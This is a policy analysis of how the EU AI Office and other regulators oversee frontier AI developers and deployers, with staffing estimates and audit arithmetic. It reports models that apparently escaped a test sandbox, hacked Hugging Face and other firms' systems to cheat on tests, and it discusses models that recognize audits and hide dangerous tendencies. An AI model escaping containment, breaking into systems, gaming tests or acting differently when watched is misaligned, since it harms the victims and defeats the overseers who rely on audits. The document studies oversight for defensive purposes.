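The FDA found records requests most useful when it asked many firms the same narrow question. The copyright requests fit that pattern, because anyone can see whether a company has published its summary. The safety requests fit it less well because they rely on written answers, and a developer can truthfully describe a good monitoring system that its staff often ignore.

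If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company for ignoring it, according to Euractiv. A company therefore loses little by being slow to answer the first request, though it risks a fine if its answer is misleading.

### Agents that attacked outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan, they were trying to cheat on the test. Days later Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

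Both developers told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The requests became public on October 9, the same day the scientific panel held a special meeting on models that escape their developers' control.

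The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the two companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) summarizes these questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, based on a Commission spokesperson's account.

The answers to some of these questions are easier to check than the answers to the general ones from August. A victim or a former employee could contradict the reported number of incidents, and the Commission can ask Hugging Face what happened without relying on OpenAI. The count would still miss any incident that neither the developer nor the victim noticed.

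On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

A fine could take years. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that the Commission also enforces directly. Its duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within four months, but did not fine the company until December 2025. At that pace, a fine for the incidents of summer 2026 would come around the end of 2028. Both developers will probably have replaced the models several times by then.

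### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The incidents happened during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply. If they are right, a developer has fewer legal duties when it knows least about what a new model can do.

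The Commission has at least two possible answers, one of which is that the exemption ends when a model goes on sale. The wording does not clearly protect a developer that was testing a model customers were already using. The outcome may therefore depend on details such as which version escaped and whether the developer had released it.

The other answer concerns the developer's duties for its released models. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But this argument still depends on the definition, because Article 55 applies only to what legally counts as a general-purpose AI model.

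Virkkunen said in June that the Act already covers AI agents, as Axios reports in *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The dispute is about whether the model was still in development, so her statement does not settle it.

The timing of the incidents may also make it difficult to fine the developers. They already had duties under the Act when the incidents took place, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2, 2026. A fine might have to be based on conduct that continued after that date, such as poor containment of models under test, or on misleading answers to the requests.

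The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide these points. Until then, the uncertainty weakens deterrence as a low probability of detection does, because a developer that thinks it has an even chance of winning in court faces half the expected fine.

### How the Office has chosen its targets

The Commission has mixed several approaches to oversight. Its options included questioning every provider, focusing on those that had not signed the code of practice, and waiting for incidents.

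The copyright requests went to companies that had visibly failed to comply. This rule takes little work to apply, and it is fair because every recipient had failed to do something specific and could have avoided the letter by doing it. But a company can stay off the list by publishing a vague or inaccurate summary.

The Commission chose which companies to ask about safety based on likely harm and how well it already knew them. It wrote to developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This saves time and rewards openness, but the Office could give the least scrutiny to the companies it trusts most, as the Federal Reserve did with Silicon Valley Bank.

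Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, providers that sign the code of practice can expect more trust, while others can expect more requests and more detailed ones. Meta is the best-known developer that did not sign, but there is no public evidence that it has received more questions than others. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and have faced the closest scrutiny so far, so signing does not protect a company after a serious incident.

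Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models, but the reported October requests went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The hacking involving Meta's models may have been less serious or less relevant to the EU, or the Commission may have questioned Meta privately. Outsiders cannot tell, because the Commission has not published which companies received requests or its criteria for choosing them. A company trying to show in a US court that officials had singled it out would face the same difficulty.

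Following up incidents is sensible, since an actual escape is much better evidence of weak containment than any questionnaire. But both companies reported the incidents themselves. If the Commission treats developers that report incidents more harshly than those that stay silent, the next developer has a reason not to report. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and setting the fine for concealment clearly higher than the fine for the incident would reduce the problem. It would also help if the Office could discover incidents on its own, and it has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, members of the public and companies that build on a developer's models.

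All known scrutiny of particular companies' safety is therefore reactive, or at least began with a list that nobody outside the Commission can see. The Office has not announced any equivalent of a programmed inspection. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, points out that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

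### National authorities

National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules for companies that use AI, such as employers and banks. Each member state had to designate its authorities by August 2025, but many missed the deadline. Even a designated authority may have no specialists. Germany, one of the larger examples, has planned about 100 posts.

These authorities have had little to inspect so far. The EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2, 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products until August 2, 2028. The bans on certain practices and the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot already apply. The delay gives governments time to recruit staff, but there is no record yet of how often the authorities inspect deployers or what they find.

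### Testers without powers

The UK AI Security Institute has more technical staff than the AI Office's safety unit has staff in total. In August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It began with £100 million in funding, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

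The Institute is not a regulator and cannot demand a model, order a change or impose a fine. When Transformer compared the two bodies, the UK had no law comparable to the AI Act for the Institute to enforce. Developers give it access voluntarily. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Such tests can find dangerous abilities that a developer missed, and companies may be more open with a body that cannot punish them. But a developer with something to hide can limit or refuse access.

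The EU was in a similar position until August 2026. According to KFGO, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model in May, but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. The Commission could not demand access then, but it can now do so from both companies.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024, a small fraction of the British budget. The center also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has published critical evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. It cannot fine anyone. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls, which a different part of the Commerce Department administers.

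| Body | Access to models | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The Commission can demand it | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary | None |
| California's attorney general | Not part of the state's frontier AI law | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | Developers file reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

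### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can sue developers that break these rules. The law does not create a team of inspectors, so the state mostly depends on what developers publish and report, and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects.

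New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and so has experience examining companies. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the office has no enforcement record.

The penalties in both states are low for companies of this size. A developer that could save $100 million by skipping safety work would still profit after a $1 million fine, even if the state were certain to find out. The developer could lose more if a court counted several violations in one case or if a public lawsuit drove away customers and staff. But for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine is about 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

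## Estimates of the staff, skills and targeting an AI regulator would need

The European Commission can fine a developer 3 percent of its turnover, but the threat of a fine is weak unless the AI Office has enough skilled staff to find violations. Proposed staffing levels range from 100 to more than 200 people, and the proposals rarely include an estimate of how many audits those people would carry out.

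### Published estimates

In December 2024, about 30 people at the AI Office were working on the AI Act. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, called for more than 200 by the end of 2025 in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). He compared this with the 200 staff the Commission had promised to enforce the Digital Services Act and the more than 150 at the UK's institute, which had no law to enforce. These comparisons show what governments were willing to pay for elsewhere, which may differ from the staff needed to audit an AI developer.

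The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter endorsed another expert group's view that the AI safety unit should have 100 people and that 200 should work on the Act as a whole. They gave no calculation for these numbers in their July 2025 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but they expected the strictest duties to apply to between 5 and 15 providers. A unit of 100 would therefore have roughly 7 to 20 people per provider.

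Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI models. Christoph, who reports the figure, does not explain how Pour Demain reached it.

The Commission has estimated the staff needed for a different task, the Office's new duty to supervise certain AI systems as well as models. According to its slides in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), this would take 53 full-time posts, compared with 117 if national authorities did the work separately. The Commission planned to fill 15 of the 53 by moving existing staff, leaving 38 to fill.

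In July 2026 the AI Office was adding 38 people, whom *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes as a team to monitor AI companies. The Commission had requested the same number of posts for its extra duties, so these appear to be those posts. If so, they add little capacity for auditing models.

Staffing ratios from other industries are a poor guide to how many people an AI regulator would need. The SEC has one member of its examination staff for every 28 firms, while the AI Office's 36 model evaluators already outnumber the expected providers by at least two to one. Whether 36 is enough depends on how long an audit takes. Researchers do use other industries to think about an AI agency's design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that they study the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA as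 possible blueprints for its structure and powers, and look to medicines and finance for lessons about managing risk.

### How many audits 36 people could carry out

The evaluation unit reportedly had 36 staff in July 2026. The other inputs below are assumptions, chosen for illustration. If each person works 200 days a year and spends 60 percent of that time on audits, the unit has 36 × 200 × 0.6 = 4,320 person-days a year for audits. An in-depth audit that occupies six people for 60 working days takes 360 person-days, so the unit can complete 12 a year. If developers make 60 major releases a year, it can audit a fifth of them.

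An audit of that length would take roughly ten times as much work as an SEC examination of an investment adviser. The table shows how many audits the unit could complete if it had more staff or changed the depth of each audit, and what share of the 60 releases those audits would cover.

| Staff | 90 person-days per audit | 360 person-days | 720 person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 48 (80%) | 12 (20%) | 6 (10%) |
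| 100 | 133 (all) | 33 (55%) | 16 (27%) |
| 160 | 213 (all) | 53 (88%) | 26 (43%) |

Even Pour Demain's 160 people could not audit every release in depth, and some of them would presumably do other work, such as checking copyright summaries.

Coverage may be better when measured by developer rather than by release. If ten developers produce all 60 releases, the unit can visit each developer once a year. One visit may be enough to check company-wide duties, such as protecting model weights from theft, but the unit would still examine only one or two of each developer's six releases.

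The workload could also grow quickly. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the code's drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. If that meant 300 releases a year, 36 people could audit 4 percent of them. The drafters therefore want the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria, so that the strictest duties apply only to the most advanced models.

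Timing is another constraint. Under the code, a developer normally gives the Office its report on a model by the day of release. A three-month audit starting from that report would finish long after customers had begun using the model, and perhaps after the developer had replaced it. The Office can start earlier, because developers must notify it when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold, but the model is still unfinished at that stage.

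### When skill deters more than extra audits

The deterrence condition multiplies the probability of inspection by the probability of detection, so doubling either one doubles the expected fine. Which one is the better investment depends on how much each costs to raise and on why auditors miss violations.

Suppose the unit audits a fifth of releases and finds 30 percent of the violations in those it audits, so it catches 6 percent of all violations. It has another €1 million a year for salaries. Hiring ten more people at €100,000 each would raise the number of audits to about 15 and the share of violations caught to 7.7 percent. Hiring two specialists at €500,000 each would add less than one audit, but would catch more violations than hiring the ten if the specialists raised the detection rate in audited releases above about 36 percent.

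Skill has a larger advantage when a team's methods cannot reveal some kinds of violation. Suppose the maximum fine is €300 million, the regulator audits the developer every year, and the team's methods can reveal only 40 percent of violations. Each audit finds three quarters of those, so the detection probability is again 30 percent.

| Yearly audits | Detection probability | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
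| One | 30% | €90 million |
| Two, with the same methods | 37.5% | €112.5 million |
| Any number, with the same methods | At most 40% | At most €120 million |
| One, with methods that can reveal 70% of violations | 52.5% | €157.5 million |

If the developer saves €130 million a year by breaking the rules, one better audit will deter it, but no number of the old audits will. Extra audits are more useful for violations that are easy to see, such as a missing document, because a junior auditor will find them almost as often as an expert.

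Skilled staff cannot make up for the limits of fines. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) questions whether fines will be enough, because many frontier developers spend far more than they earn. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion and costs of €10 billion would face a maximum fine of €60 million, or 0.6 percent of its costs. Such a company may worry more about an order to withdraw its model than about the fine.

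### Skills, pay and access

An in-depth audit requires at least four kinds of expertise. Model evaluators design tests and judge whether a good result means the model is safe or the test was too easy. Security specialists check who can copy the weights and whether a test environment can contain the model. Forensic analysts reconstruct events from logs. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain why events are hard to reconstruct when they involve agents, which act on their own over many steps. Harm may come from a combination of the model, the tools it used and the setting, and several companies may each hold part of the record. Lawyers turn the findings into a case that can withstand challenge in court.

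The code's drafters also wanted a small unit to follow developments at the frontier. They had found that the Office's staff were always working to urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of looking ahead.

Low pay and slow hiring have held back the AI Office, and the UK's institute partly shows how to fix both. According to the drafters, the institute recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by using its own headhunters, meeting candidates in California, paying technical staff well above normal government rates and making decisions quickly. Even if the EU did the same, its citizenship rule would leave it with fewer people to choose from. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that few AI experts are European citizens, and that those in demand often move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

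Hiring from developers creates conflicts of interest. A former employee knows the company's weak points, but may own its shares or hope to return. The regulator can make recruits sell their shares and bar them from cases involving their old employer for a year or two. In a unit of 36, that bar could leave nobody with the right expertise to audit a particular company.

Testing also takes computing power. According to the Commission's slides, assessing general-purpose AI requires "large GPU clusters" (many specialized chips working together), while simple rule-based AI needs only standard servers. A regulator can save money by running its tests on the developer's computers, but it must then make sure the developer cannot watch the tests.

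Regulators' legal access to people and premises is improving. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products are safe, can enter business premises and inspect without warning, although the articles on general-purpose models give the Commission no right to search offices. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Office has some of these authorities' powers when the same company makes both a model and the system built on it. The Commission expects national authorities to help it with on-site investigations, and McNeil reports that it reserves the right to interview company staff. These powers will be hard to use against a developer whose engineers and records are in California.

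### Models that recognize tests

An unannounced inspector can reach a drug plant before anyone has time to clean it. An AI model is harder to test by surprise, because it may recognize the test, for example from a contrived scenario or an unrealistic reply from a simulated tool. If it then behaves more carefully than it does with customers, the auditor will miss the problem.

Suppose a set of tests would expose a dangerous tendency 40 percent of the time in a model that did not recognize it was being tested. If the model recognizes a test in 90 percent of cases and hides the tendency in half of those, detection falls to 0.4 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 22 percent. Repeating the tests would help little if the model recognized them for the same reason each time.

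Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can check it for signs that the model suspects a test. But a model may suspect a test without writing that down, so the absence of such signs does not prove that the test was realistic.

Auditors can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real use. They can also study logs of what the model did for actual customers. Both methods depend on the developer's records, so access to logs becomes more important as models get better at recognizing tests. Test recognition does not affect audits of how a company protects its weights or whether its staff followed the release procedure, since neither depends on how the model behaves.

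### Resident inspectors, private auditors and software

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Two residents at each of ten AI developers would occupy 20 of the AI Office's 36 evaluators, leaving enough for five in-depth audits a year. Residents could learn how a company works in practice and hear about a rushed release before it happened. But after years in the same building, they might come to see the company's habits as normal. Rotating them would reduce this risk but lose some of what they had learned. The United States could place residents more easily than the EU, since most of the leading developers are American.

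Licensed private auditors would add people the regulator cannot hire itself. On the same assumptions, auditing all 60 releases in depth would take 180 auditors. The Office's 36 evaluators could then repeat 12 of the audits, or a fifth, which is the share of pollution readings re-checked under the Gujarat auditor reform.

The code already requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their models, according to AI Frontiers. The regulator could assign these evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund, to avoid the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had before the reform.

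The main objection to private auditors is that there are too few of them. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the Office's own unit. If only three firms qualify and all three also sell testing services to developers, random assignment will not remove their incentive to please developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favors legal protection for outside evaluators, known as "safe harbors", which might encourage more researchers to do this work.

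Automated auditing could cover every release, because software can run a standard set of tests, and AI agents can read logs and write new tests much faster than people can. If each of the 60 releases took 20 person-days of human supervision, the unit could screen all of them and still complete eight in-depth audits. However, a developer can train a model to pass a fixed set of tests, and an AI auditor may have the same blind spots as the model it examines, especially if one company made both. Automated results are more useful for deciding which models need closer examination than for declaring a model safe.

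### What should prompt an audit

When a regulator oversees only a dozen developers, random selection is more useful for choosing what to check than for choosing whom to audit. Suppose a developer reports 40 test results and four of them are false. An auditor who repeats ten at random has a 70 percent chance of repeating at least one false result. Because the developer cannot know which ten the auditor will choose, it has a reason to report all 40 honestly. Many random checks will go to harmless details, but the regulator can reduce this waste by giving the results that matter most a higher chance of selection.

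Incidents are a good reason to open an inquiry because auditors can tell where to look and victims often have evidence. The code requires a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the inquiry starts only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first serious incident is a catastrophe. Developers also have less reason to search for incidents if each one they find leads to an inquiry.

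Whistleblowers can reveal things that leave no trace in a model, such as a manager overruling the safety team. The code's drafters asked for a channel that allowed anonymous communication, set deadlines for replies and made clear when staff may disclose trade secrets. The Commission now has a confidential reporting tool, but it depends on people taking personal risks. A safety team may be so small that the company can guess who made the report, and the employee may have valuable shares to lose. The regulator also needs enough staff to read the reports, as the FDA's loss of the first Abbott complaint showed.

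### Charging developers for their own oversight

If 160 staff cost €250,000 each per year, including computing power, the regulator would need €40 million a year. Ten developers sharing this equally would each pay €4 million, or 0.04 percent of turnover for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. These fees would give the regulator a steadier income than an annual budget and could grow with the industry.

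The FDA collects its fees from many drug companies. An AI regulator with ten payers would depend much more on each of them, and if one left the European market, the regulator would lose a tenth of its fee income. The law could set the fee as a share of turnover, so that developers could not negotiate it, and make it payable whatever the audits found. Fees alone would not solve the hiring problem, because the regulator would also need permission to pay more than the usual civil service rates.

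### Targeting frontier developers

A regulator overseeing ten developers with capacity for 12 audits a year could audit each developer annually and keep two audits for incidents. With 15 developers, it could not audit them all every year. It could audit the eight with the most capable models every year, choose three of the other seven by lottery and hold one audit in reserve.

The regulator should choose most of what each audit covers according to likely harm, for example whether a model can help someone build a weapon and whether the developer can contain the model during tests. It can choose the audit dates and a sample of the developer's claims to check at random. It should audit a developer again within months of finding a serious violation.

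Escalating scrutiny of this kind will work only if auditors become good at finding violations. In the worked example of Harrington's model, firms stopped responding when inspections caught fewer than 71 percent of violations. A regulator that catches 30 percent of violations should improve its methods before it relies on the threat of more frequent audits.

The regulator also needs information that does not come from the developer. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that auditors receive detailed, anonymized reports on how the largest data centers are using their chips. Regulators could inspect the data centers to check the reports. A developer would then find it harder to hide a large training run, much as Danish employees cannot easily hide wages that their employers report. However, chip records show only how much computing a developer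 used, not whether the resulting model is safe. They would also be less useful if developers could train powerful models with much less computing power.

### Targeting deployers

Regulators need a different approach to companies that use AI because there are so many of them. On the same assumptions, a national authority with 100 people, about the number Germany has planned, would have 12,000 person-days a year. If each inspection took five person-days, the authority could carry out 2,400 a year. With 50,000 of these companies to oversee, it would inspect each one about once every 21 years.

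The authority can oversee more companies by starting with their suppliers. If 2,000 employers use the same software to screen job applicants, one thorough audit of the software may reveal a fault that affects all of them. Inspectors would still have to visit some employers, since an employer can misuse sound software or skip the human review that the law requires.

The authority could rank the remaining deployers by how many people their systems affect, how serious a wrong decision would be, and what complaints it has received. It should choose perhaps a tenth of its inspections at random, because people who never learn that software rejected them will not complain. The random inspections would also give the authority a first estimate of how common violations are and data to improve the ranking. If 240 of them found violations at 24 deployers, the true rate would probably be between 7 and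 14 percent.

Some companies may not know whether the strict rules apply to them. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of them. The pyramid of sanctions suits such cases because a company that has honestly misread an unclear rule needs an explanation more than a fine.

### Which evidence transfers to AI

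Most of the evidence from other fields concerns regulators that oversee thousands of firms, so more of it applies to deployers than to frontier developers.

| Finding in another field | Frontier developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors report more honestly when the firm does not choose or pay them | Probably applies, if there are enough auditors | Probably applies |
| Extra inspections achieve little if penalties rarely follow | Applies | Applies |
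| Inspections reduce injuries at the workplaces inspected | Weak guide, since problems are harder to find and fix | Plausible for faults that are cheap to fix |
| News of a large fine improves compliance at other firms | Adds little, since the few developers already watch each other | Plausible within an industry |
| Letters stating the chance of an audit increase honest reporting | Adds little if every developer expects a yearly audit | Worth testing |
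| Algorithms choose better targets than officials do | Does not apply, with so few firms and known violations | May apply after years of partly random inspections |

The lesson about honest auditors is the most useful for frontier developers, because it depends on who chooses and pays the auditor rather than on the technology. But re-checks would expose lenient auditors less reliably in AI than in Gujarat, where an engineer could repeat a pollution reading to tell whether the auditor had lied. Two competent teams can test the same AI model and honestly disagree about whether it is dangerous. Regulators could begin by re-checking narrower claims, such as whether a developer ran a test and reported the result correctly.

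The lessons from inquiries into regulatory failures also apply well to AI. In the Madoff and Boeing cases, officials relied on the company's own account of what they most needed to check. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it read a developer's safety report without repeating any of the tests.

The direction of an effect found in other kinds of regulation is much more likely to hold for AI than its size. OSHA's inspections reduced serious injuries by about 9 percent, but no comparable figure exists for AI audits, and a trial with ten developers would be too small to produce one. There are enough deployers for a trial. An authority could choose which deployers to inspect by lottery, send some of the others a letter stating their chance of an audit, and compare all the groups a year later.

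Such a trial would also need a measure of harm that does not come from the companies. The California study of workplace inspections used workers' compensation claims, and the Gujarat experiments used independent pollution readings. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents after an AI model's release, which could eventually serve this purpose. But reports might rise after an audit just because people had learned how to file them, so the authority would also need to check a random sample of the decisions companies had made with AI.
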